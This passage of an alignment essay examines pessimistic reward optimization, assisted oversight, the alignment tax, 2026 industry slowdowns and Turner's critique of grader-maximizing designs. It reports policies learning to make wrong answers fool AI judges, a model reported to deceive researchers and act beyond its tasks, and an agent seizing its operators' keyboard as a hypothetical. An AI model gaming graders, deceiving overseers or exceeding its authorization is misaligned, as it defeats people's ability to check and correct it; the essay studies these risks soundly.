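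Abilities gained on checkable tasks may not carry over to others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy for their training task but fell back on a brittle one elsewhere. Even if the abilities do carry over, the original checks won't cover the new tasks. A system that learned to reason well by proving theorems might also propose an excellent plan for preventing a famine, but the proof checker couldn't score the plan, so a cautious system would still have to treat it as doubtful.

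### Judging with AI help

People still have to judge plans like that, so the other way to extend the region is to help them judge better. They could start by reading the system's reasoning, but *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce reasoning that others can check. In one of its tests, another model tries to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

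Researchers have proposed several forms of assisted oversight:

- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.
- In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use those assistants to help evaluate harder tasks.
- In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor. It succeeds if the model picks up what the supervisor was trying to teach without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

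Debate and recursive reward modelling depend on AI systems that find real flaws. The OlympiadBench results in the table above show that a weak critic helps little. When the smaller model reported an error in its own answer, the answer was wrong 96 percent of the time, but it missed seven out of eight wrong answers. These figures imply that discarding the answers it rejected cut the share of wrong ones only from about 50 to 46 percent. The larger model caught just 8.8 percent of its wrong answers. An objection from such a critic is strong evidence of an error, but a cautious system should hardly lower its uncertainty when the critic finds nothing. Debate might do better, because it rewards an opponent for finding flaws, whereas these small models were checking their own work.

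Optimization can also corrupt the judge's verdicts. Yang and colleagues report that a system trained to satisfy an AI judge without reference answers can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and that the same answers can fool judges from other model families. A panel of different judges could therefore accept the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also describe a judge trained only on its own majority votes, which drifted until it labelled every answer as correct.

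The remedies in the survey combine human-style judgment with stricter evidence. SPELL, the system with the drifting judge, compares its judge's verdicts with rule-based results on questions that have checkable answers. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate computer interfaces, disregards an agent's claim of success and grants the reward only if repeated judgments of the screenshots are unanimous. This is much like using the lowest score from an ensemble to rate a plan, and both methods can fail when the judgments share a mistake. SPELL's approach is better protected against such mistakes, as long as a judge that is accurate on checkable questions is also accurate on the rest.

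### Trusting a result because of how it was produced

People sometimes have good reason to trust a result they can't judge at all, like the chess player in Kosoy's example who knows a move came from an exhaustive search.

The player has to trust the search procedure instead of the move. She needs to know that an exhaustive search can't return a bad move, that this search was exhaustive, and that its target was the outcome she wants. A proof kernel meets similar conditions, so mathematicians can rely on a proof that none of them has read.

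Few procedures are this dependable. Computers have searched all chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, but the full game is far too large to search completely. AlphaGo chose move 37 using a partial search guided by learned estimates, so the only evidence spectators got from knowing the move's source was AlphaGo's record. A good record is useful evidence about similar cases, but plan C is unlike anything in the record.

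Outside games, the procedure may also solve the wrong problem. For example, an exhaustive search of an economic simulation finds the best policy for the simulation, but that policy might exploit a feature that the real economy lacks.

A cautious system has to be designed to use evidence that an unfamiliar action is sound. If it measured uncertainty by unfamiliarity, it would penalize a strange winning move even after a complete search had proved the move sound. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could in principle do better, because it can learn from experience that a procedure is reliable even when each result is new. However, its doom models would still keep it from using a result to cause something unprecedented.

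### Flaws that labels do not reveal

Conservative reward optimization assumes that a system can tell when its reward is doubtful. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a reason to expect that it often can't. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. A standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

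In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to another are

default + attention × difference in true value

The default covers influences such as order, format and habit. With a default of 0 and attention of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With attention at 0.1, people choose an answer that is 3 points better 57 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, and the reward model estimates the gap at 0.3 points. More labels reduce the uncertainty in that estimate but don't correct it.

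Suppose plan C looks very impressive but is really worth 3, which is 4 points less than B. C's default advantage over B is 3.2, and attention to its flaw is only 0.05, so the log-odds of choosing C are 3.2 − 0.05 × 4 = 3. People prefer C 95 percent of the time, and the reward model places it 3 points above B, as in the original table. With ten thousand such comparisons, the model would estimate this gap to within about 0.1. C's estimated value would stay at 10 and its apparent uncertainty would shrink, so the cautious system would choose C even though B is better.

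If AI assistance raised attention to 1 and left the default unchanged, the log-odds of choosing C would fall to −0.8. People would then choose C only 31 percent of the time, and the reward model would rank B first. Xing also shows that, for a given gap, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better is inversely proportional to the square of attention. Raising attention from 0.05 to 1 therefore reduces the number about 400-fold. Selecting better questions can't replace attention, so an agent that asks a mentor for help gains little if the mentor can't see the flaw either.

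Human comparisons can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. For example, three essays might have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People might prefer the best essay to each of the others 52.5 percent of the time, because its strengths are subtle, but prefer the middle essay to the worst one 62 percent of the time, because the contrast is obvious. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair would then score the middle essay highest.

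Xing proves that choices alone cannot in general separate value, attention and defaults, no matter how many labels are collected or how they are analyzed. So no uncertainty estimate computed only from such choices can reliably expose a hidden flaw. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, contain cycles that sampling noise does not explain and that cannot be reproduced by giving each model a single score. Uneven attention would cause such cycles, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

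Xing found that response times in a dataset of visual comparisons carried information about the size of a difference that the choices did not. A reward model that also used response times might distinguish some close calls from hidden flaws. It would do less well when nobody suspects a plan's flaw, because people may then approve the plan quickly and confidently.

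## Whether a cautious system can compete with an incautious one

Better checks may eventually show that plan C is sound, and a cautious system will then choose it, but a rival that skips the checks can choose it today. If C works out, the rival gains 3 points over plan B, which gives developers who want to keep up a reason to drop their caution too. A safe method protects nobody if no one uses it, and it may not protect even a company that uses it alone. For example, if ten companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing a worldwide disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is 63 percent. Adding an eleventh company that is perfectly safe does not reduce that chance.

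Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, described this predicament in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He is terrified of a situation where an algorithm's outputs are especially likely to be valuable and especially likely to be disastrous, in both cases for reasons he doesn't understand. Using them risks disaster, but if he holds back, "I'm leaving some value on the table, which my competitors could take." The people willing to accept the risk would then steer the future.

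The alignment tax is AI safety researchers' term for what developers give up to avoid that risk. *Alignment Tax*, a forum reference page by markovial and Dakara, includes developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money, all measured against an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum at which the aligned system is useless. For the cases in between, Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. Paying can mean persuading individual developers to accept the tax or, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* adds, helping groups of them to coordinate.

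Cautious reward optimization can cost a developer performance, computation and human time, and these costs change in different ways as systems improve.

### Lost performance

Caution lowers performance when a doubtful estimate turns out to be right. In the earlier example, a plan's uncertainty grew with the square of its distance d from anything people had judged, and the cautious system stopped at d = 2, where the estimated reward is 8. A rival that searches out to d = 4 finds a plan with an estimate of 10, and one that searches out to d = 10 finds one with an estimate of 16. If those estimates are right, the cautious system's shortfall grows from 2 points to 8 as rivals search further.

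This loss would disappear in the version of the example where uncertainty grew more slowly, so a developer can't know its size in advance. A developer that has never tried plan C doesn't know whether it gave up 3 points or avoided a failure by being cautious.

### More samples or a larger model

A quantilizer with q set to one in 1,000 draws about 1,000 answers from a language model to return one, so each answer takes about 1,000 times as much compute as a single sample. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn objects that this yields few bits of optimization power. Each bit halves the options, so 1,000 samples give about 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. He thinks developers would probably do better to use larger models and train them for longer.

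In 2021, Christiano guessed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given task about once a year. At that rate, a developer who uses 16 times as much computation per answer is about four years behind a rival who gets the same quality from one sample, and a developer who uses 1,000 times as much is about ten years behind. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that doubling the size of a brain helps about as much as quadrupling the number of people. By that rule, increasing size helps more than increasing numbers, although a thousand attempts at one answer are not quite like a thousand workers.

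However, Jermyn's comparison leaves out that a larger model that imitates people gets better at predicting them, which is different from outdoing them. A developer who wants work better than the model's examples still needs some form of selection, whatever the model's size.

A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested reducing the amount of sampling by training a student model on the selected answers. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers with q at one in 1,000, which takes a one-time total of ten million samples. If the student then answers a billion requests with one sample each, the selection adds about 1 percent to the number of samples. Without the student, answering those requests would take a trillion samples.

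The commenter suggested this in passing, on the condition that "safety was actually solved". The condition matters because a student only approximates the quantilizer, so the developer saves computation but loses the quantilizer's exact guarantee. The student may leave some probability on answers that the quantilizer would never give, and Cohen and colleagues' coin example shows how a later optimizer could exploit that probability.

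Other cautious methods take much less compute. An ensemble of five reward models requires five times as much scoring as a single model, and a KL penalty requires a reference model, but if developers use them only in training, the finished system uses no more compute per answer than any other. The added compute becomes a serious problem when a method requires extra work on every answer.

### Waiting for a person

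Pessimistic agents also take up people's time with their requests for help. The theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda allows about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. If the agent acts once a second and a person takes ten minutes to answer each request, the steps take 12 days and the waiting adds another 14. Over a trillion steps, the theorem allows two million requests, and the waiting adds only about 0.1 percent to the running time.

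A trillion seconds is about 32,000 years, so a developer would have to run many copies that pool what they learn to reach that stage. A hundred thousand copies could reach it in about four months, with roughly 500 people answering questions full time. That is a small expense for a large company, but a start-up with one agent and one expert would spend more time waiting than working.

Ten minutes is also a guess that suits easy questions. As the agent learns, it stops asking about routine matters, and the remaining questions may concern plans that an expert needs months to assess. Some work cannot wait for a reply. An agent defending a computer network against an automated attack, for example, may lose the network while it waits.

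### Whether a somewhat superhuman system is enough

A cautious system can be useful without matching every rival. Kosoy accepts that her system might lose to an unconstrained one, in chess and elsewhere, but thinks it might be good enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, likewise sets a standard that requires neither keeping pace with extremely incautious developers nor remaining safe at every higher level of capability. He wants to keep open the options of getting the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents, and of giving up some benefits for safety.

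Christiano wants his AI to work as effectively as any other, and he told Filan that this separates him from Yudkowsky. But he also said that AI might transform the world before it regularly does things that people can't evaluate, which is a reason to think that modest systems could do a great deal. His example was an AI that writes emails. After sending a hundred billion of them, it may predict far better than any person which wording gets a reply, but its user can read the reply and judge the result. A cautious system could become superhuman at work like this. Christiano contrasted writing emails with drafting an infrastructure bill, where people would find it very hard to say which of two versions is better.

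The argument that a cautious system only needs to be good enough works best when success does not depend on beating a competitor. A vaccine protects people equally well whether or not another system could have designed it in half the time. In trading, warfare or network defence, a system that is far better than any human can still lose to a better one. Anyone who relies on this argument has to believe that most important tasks are like designing a vaccine, or that defenders have advantages that make up for a weaker system.

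Somewhat superhuman cautious systems also need time to achieve something lasting before less cautious systems leave them far behind. They would have to do so in the interval between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Christiano's best guess was that this interval would last one to five years, and he thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of only a month. One lasting achievement could be progress in alignment research, most of which Christiano expects AI systems to do eventually. If a cautious system found ways to be cautious that sacrificed less performance, its successors could compete more easily. But people may be unable to tell a sound alignment proposal from one that only looks sound, which would give a pessimistic system good reason to avoid the boldest ideas.

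### When caution makes a better product

A more cautious system may also do better work than one that exploits its reward, as it did in several of the experiments described earlier. A developer who cared only about profit would then choose the cautious method.

This assumes that customers notice the difference. If they like the same long, confident, wrong answers that the reward model scores highly, the incautious product will outsell the better one. It also assumes that the developer bears the harm. Suppose plan C earns a company 3 more than plan B, but has a one in 1,000 chance of doing 100,000 worth of damage. The expected damage is 100, so the world would be much better off with B. But if the company is worth only 1,000, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is 1 and it still comes out ahead with C. Competition can therefore encourage caution against frequent, visible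 failures but discourage it against the rare disasters that much of the theory of pessimism is meant to address.

### What developers gave up in 2026

How developers acted in 2026 is some evidence of what they will give up for safety. But they were deciding when to train and release models, which is only indirectly relevant to how a system should treat a doubtful reward.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its safety policy in February so that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. This is understandable, since a pause by one of several equal rivals may only change who reaches the same capabilities first. But developers are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the revised commitment offers the least protection.

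OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September, when it dropped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later called this a "real competitive cost" and said that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

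OpenAI's explanation for holding the model back fits the argument that caution can improve a product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. Business customers would object to both faults. So the decision shows that OpenAI would delay a flawed product, but it is weaker evidence that the company would hold back one that customers liked and only its safety researchers distrusted.

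The delay was also short. On 17 November, nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed it outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, without giving them internet access. If the claim is right, a leading developer can pause training for some weeks and keep its place. A penalty on uncertain plans is a different kind of sacrifice because it applies to every decision for as long as the developer keeps it.

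Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, but that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The company had already moved dozens of engineers from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

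Investors did not seem to mind the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent that day, though the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because a broker began recommending the shares and they joined an MSCI stock index on the same day. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks that slowing down suits the companies because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, the delay partly saved Anthropic money, and we can't infer from it that Anthropic would accept a lasting competitive disadvantage.

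### The same cost for everyone

Caution puts a company at a disadvantage only if its rivals are less cautious. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower progress on 12 September, within nine hours of one another. Their common position suggests that at least some of them didn't think they could slow down alone without falling behind.

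By the end of November, the proposals had become more specific. Amodei's second essay on the subject, published with the announcement of Anthropic's delay, set out five principles for a federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors without human involvement. According to UA.News, Amodei suggests that developers at first wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, with limited exceptions for safety work.

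Such a wait would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, because a developer could spend those weeks having people examine doubtful plans while its rivals were waiting too. It would not oblige anyone to optimize cautiously.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards are essential if progress is to continue without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Amodei wants government bodies and licensed auditors to enforce the rules. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to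 a company that broke the rules.

Shared rules would remove the competitive penalty only if they covered everyone who could build a rival system. Amodei would apply his rules to companies at or near the frontier and let regulators decide where the frontier begins. A US law would not bind developers in other countries. A private agreement among competitors to slow down might count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the accusation unconvincing because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is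 public.

Regulators would also need to measure whatever they regulate. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Caution about rewards would be much harder for an inspector to measure than the date training began or the amount of computation it used. A rule that every developer must set λ to at least 1 would barely constrain developers, because λ only multiplies an estimate of uncertainty that the developer also supplies. A company under pressure could obey the rule with five reward models so alike that they almost never disagreed, and its system would pick plan C as readily as before. Auditors could test for exploited rewards instead of inspecting the method, but they would catch only the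 exploits they knew how to recognize.

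## Whether pessimism is temporary or permanent

How long caution has to last affects whether developers will adopt it, since a developer who would refuse to limit its systems forever might accept limits for two years. Some researchers hope that cautious systems will help people find a better method, after which the caution can end. But some pessimism may always be necessary, and the theory of pessimistic agents suggests that pessimism fades for some plans and not for others.

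### Caution as a stopgap

Gillen, who proposed setting a quantilizer's q by how well its reward generalizes, sees his method as temporary. In the comments on his post, he wrote that he expects people to use the first softly optimizing general AI to help find a more permanent solution to alignment, then use that solution to build a more powerful system. He wants an assistant that works on narrow problems, such as running an experiment or solving a piece of mathematics. People would label examples of the task done well and badly, without having to describe everything they value. Gillen thinks this is feasible because uncertainty is easier to learn than values. The system could simply become more uncertain as a situation gets further from its training data.

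Yudkowsky wrote Arbital's page on mild optimization with a "task AGI" in mind, an advanced system that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. He treats mildness as a fallback that designers should not plan to rely on, and says they should make every other part of the system as sound as they can.

A temporary measure also needs a plan for what follows it. Carlsmith points out that a world that avoids building superintelligent agents must either prevent them forever or eventually face the problem they pose, and then handle it or fail. Controlling such agents while giving up most of their benefits may not last either, if people need those benefits to maintain the arrangement.

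The plan asks a mild system to help design a stronger one. This is awkward because, according to Arbital, the central unsolved problem of mild optimization is how to prevent something very similar. A system that avoids unreasonable effort may find that building a maximizer is the easiest way to finish its task. Yudkowsky suggests allowing a mild system to build another AI only if the new one is equally mild, but that rule would also stop it from building the successor Gillen has in mind. People would have to build the successor themselves from the system's research, so they would need to judge whether the research was sound.

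### Whether a safe system can do the research

The stopgap works only if a system cautious enough to be safe is also good enough at research. Suppose the research takes 200 separate tasks, each needing a quantilizer with q at one in 1,000. With a record of a million disaster-free human decisions, the upper limit on such a quantilizer's disaster rate was 0.3 percent per task, which puts the limit on the chance of at least one disaster during the project at 45 percent. Lowering the project's limit to 1 percent would take a record of about 60 million disaster-free decisions.

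If the best tenth of human attempts is good enough, q can be 1/10, and the original million records limit the total risk to about 0.6 percent. The system could then contribute mainly by working fast. But the limit rises with the number of tasks, and 20,000 tasks at this setting bring it back to 45 percent.

These are worst-case limits, and research is probably safer than most work. A report that people read before acting can do less damage than a trade or a command to a machine. A cautious system could also do much useful work that others can check, such as proofs and experiments. The plan is weakest when the system proposes a reason to stop being cautious. Like plan C, that proposal would be unfamiliar and look extremely valuable, so a consistently pessimistic system would give it a low score.

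A commenter on Gillen's post argued that developers will always be tempted to let the system optimize slightly harder and, because each increase does little harm, may learn only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen agreed, but thought people might be less tempted to change a calculated q than one picked by hand.

Researchers could test the plan to use pessimism as a stopgap by giving a cautious system alignment problems that they have solved but not published. They would run the system at the strictest setting they would require for real use. If it solved no more of the problems than its base policy did, while looser settings solved many, that would be strong evidence against the plan. Developers repeatedly loosening their limits without better evidence about the reward would also count against the plan, because it depends on them waiting for that evidence.

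### A reward written without lava in mind

The case for permanent pessimism starts from situations that nobody considered when setting the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects the terrain to be only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't account for the lava that the robot later encounters.

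Their solution treats Alice's stated reward as evidence about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(skill × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in the training setting)

Here "skill" is a number for how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, a reward that punishes lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so Alice's choice is no evidence about which she meant, and the robot has to allow for both. More tests on lava-free maps would not reduce its uncertainty about lava.

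The robot doesn't become careful just by knowing that it is uncertain. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. A detour takes seven steps, so it is worth 3. The direct route takes four steps but crosses one square of lava, which might be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
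| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximizes the average of the possible rewards drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single, certain reward, so it ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples possible rewards and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

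The robot's caution depends on whether it assumes the worst about a whole path or about each square separately. Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and either the lava is worth 10 and the ice −10, or the reverse. The whole path is worth 0 in both cases, but assuming the worst at each square gives it a value of −20. In a preliminary comparison, the square-by-square rule was substantially more reliable. The researchers think this is because a limited sample of reward functions may include a bad value for each kind of terrain without including any single function that gives all of them bad values.

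The rewards also need a common reference point. The best one in the same comparison was the robot's average experience in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also lists comparing against baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

### What happened in Lavaland

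Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while lava covered 5 percent of the test map. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot could read terrain types directly. One just added lava. The other gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Two harder versions had no lava detector. Each square produced 50 noisy numbers that depended on its terrain, and the designer's reward came either from a formula fitted to those numbers or from a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and target.

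The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and also avoided it when the reward came from the raw numbers. A robot that took the stated reward at face value touched lava more often. Every method did worse with the classifier, because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target.

These results show that a system can act cautiously around a danger that its designer forgot. But the designer was simulated, and the true reward was always a simple weighted sum of features. The method's hypotheses must include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) similarly assumes a prior over true rewards that the system can update, at least approximately. If the robot represented terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of these would describe what Alice wants, and the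 worst case over such sums could be badly wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that Alice's errors are not systematic.

"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that its robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and says that follow-up questions to the designer will probably be important. The worst-case rule discourages those questions. Suppose that asking Alice about lava reduces the robot's reward by 1. If she confirms that lava is bad, the robot takes the detour and ends up with 2. Otherwise, it takes the direct route and ends up with 5 or 15. Asking therefore yields about 7.3 on average, so even a robot that maximizes the average would rather ask than take the direct route without asking. The pessimistic robot never asks, because the worst case after asking is 2 and the detour guarantees 3. Left to itself, it would stay ignorant about lava forever. This is why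 designs such as Cohen and Hutter's need a separate rule for consulting a person.

### Errors that a harder search keeps finding

One argument for permanent pessimism is that new situations may keep arising, since the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex only very slowly as data accumulates. A second is that the optimizer's curse gets worse when a more capable system selects from more plans, which would be true even in a world without surprises.

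Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates of their value have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. It will overrate the plan it chooses by about 3.2 on average. If better feedback halves the errors but the system now searches a trillion plans, it will overrate its choice by about 3.6. So improving the reward doesn't necessarily reduce this overestimate if the search improves as well.

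The tendency to overrate the highest-scoring plan is not enough to justify pessimism, though. If every plan is equally uncertain, penalizing uncertainty doesn't change which one is chosen. And a system that starts with the right prior can correct its estimates by pulling high scores towards the average, with no further caution. The argument for permanent pessimism is that the prior will also have flaws, and that a wide enough search will find them. This is plausible for human values, because nobody can list every possibility in advance, but less so for a narrow task with a reliable check.

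Formal work also addresses how much agreement about values is possible. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* models alignment as communication between agents with different priors and presents lower bounds that don't depend on a particular method of learning rewards. Such bounds could help explain why some uncertainty remains after any realistic amount of feedback, but they would not show that assuming the worst is the right response.

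The view that pessimism is permanent predicts that a learned reward will always be less accurate on the highest-scoring plans. Researchers could test this in a series of new settings where the outcomes later become clear. If the error on the highest-scoring plans stayed as small as the average error as systems searched harder, and removing the pessimism penalty never lowered the true reward, there would be little reason to keep the penalty.

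### Where the penalty fades

Pessimism can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proves a result that Cohen and Hutter call "Merging of Top Opinions", about the top set of world-models the agent uses for its worst case. With probability 1, the predictions of even the worst model in this set converge to the truth, meaning that the largest difference between the model's probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to zero.

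A model that keeps predicting badly loses its weight, but there may be infinitely many models, so a different wrong one could still enter the top set at every step. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the models' long-run weights add up to 1, which means weight can't keep shifting to new models. After some point, the top set contains only models from a finite group, and the predictions of every model in that group converge to the truth.

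Applied to an agent, the lemma implies that the models come to agree about the results of the agent's own behaviour. Suppose plan A succeeds 60 percent of the time. One model predicts this, and a rival that is initially equally likely predicts 50 percent. After about 150 uses of plan A, the rival will typically have less than 5 percent of the agent's belief, so an agent with β at 0.95 will ignore it. This raises the worst case for plan A from 0.5 to 0.6 and removes the penalty. An agent with β at 1 − 10⁻⁸ would need about 900 uses before it ignored the rival.

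Suppose that each model comes in two versions, one in which plan C is excellent and one in which it is ruinous, and that the ruinous version has 10 percent of the weight. Both versions predict the same observations as long as the agent uses only plan A, so their shares stay at 90 and 10 percent however many times it uses that plan. At β = 0.95, the worst case for plan C is therefore still ruin. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty". In this example, pessimism also prevents the agent from getting the evidence that would end it.

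The mentor's actions are the main way to reduce the agent's pessimism. A lemma shows that the top models also come to predict another policy correctly if the agent keeps following that policy with some minimum probability. So while the mentor is regularly in charge, the penalty on the mentor's actions can shrink. But the probability that the agent asks for help falls towards zero. If the mentor hasn't tried plan C by the time requests become rare, the penalty on it may last unless people arrange to test it.

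The doom models keep the penalty in place for events that have never happened. Cohen and Hutter also show in a corollary that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never find such an event useful by its own worst-case estimate.

This combination is attractive for safety. In the operators' keyboard example, the two hypotheses about the reward can agree forever about ordinary work but still disagree about seizing the keyboard, where caution is needed. But the lemma does not guarantee that fading is safe. If raters consistently overlook a flaw, every model will come to predict their mistaken approval, and the penalty will disappear while the error remains.

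This view could fail in practice in two ways. First, a system's models might keep disagreeing about its routine behaviour despite plenty of new feedback. (Coste and colleagues saw disagreement grow during training, but their reward models received no new labels, so that isn't a counterexample.) Second, the disagreement might shrink, but a later, independent check might find errors as large as before. The second result would be more worrying, because the system's confidence would seem justified.

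### Whether the system should maximize a score at all

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the problem starts with a design used in many proposals, in which one part of a system suggests plans and another part, the grader, scores them. A planning part that aims only for high scores has an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". On this view, developers should abandon the design rather than use pessimism to repair it.

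Turner illustrates the point with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about those things or about how she would rate his behaviour. At first both versions of the boy act alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. The boy who cares about ratings begins to spend time near the gym teacher. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a meaningless string of symbols that made his model of his mother return an enormous rating. The boy who cares about hard work would have no reason to look for such a string.

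Turner also notes that fooling the grader seems to be as much of a problem for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for complicated human values. He takes this as a sign that the problem comes from the design rather than the goals.

Gillen first replied that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader internally, and that Turner had offered no concrete alternative. Turner answered that merely using evaluations is harmless. He gave the example of someone who compares five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, without trying to make his sense of fun return a high number. Turner also pointed to his outline of an agent that looks for changes to its plan and judges them by their predicted consequences. Gillen withdrew the criticism and said he would need to think more about the distinction.

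Another critic asked why that outline didn't count as maximizing a grader, since its search kept the changes that scored well with its internal sense of what is valuable. The critic and Turner eventually seemed to agree that it was a different design, but still disagreed about which design would take more work to get right. The critic argued that instilling exactly the right values is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. Turner replied that the values don't have to be perfect, because a system with an ordinary decent person's values would not look for its own mistakes, whereas a system that maximizes scores will exploit any mistake in the grader.

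A further reply was that the conflict remains but moves out of sight. The system itself would decide which ideas count as tricks. If its values came out slightly wrong, a plan that horrified its designers might strike it as a clever solution. This seems right to me as a limit on Turner's argument, 

because the boy who cares about hard work would also meet situations his mother never considered, and would need some way to act when he was unsure what hard work meant there.

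Turner's objection concerns how a finished system makes decisions. It applies directly to Cohen and Hutter's agent, the Lavaland robot and best-of-n sampling, which all pick whatever a scoring rule ranks highest. It applies less clearly to KL penalties and reward-model ensembles that developers use only in training, since Turner accepts that a grader could help train a system that cares about the right things. Such a grader can still reward the wrong behaviour, so caution might remain useful in training even if finished systems no longer maximized a score.

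An experiment could offer a trained system a plan that the system can tell would score well only because the scoring is faulty. On Turner's account, a system with the right kind of values should decline such plans, even as its search improves. If systems trained this way increasingly chose plans that met their internal standards without achieving the intended result, his proposed design would have the same weakness as the one he criticizes.
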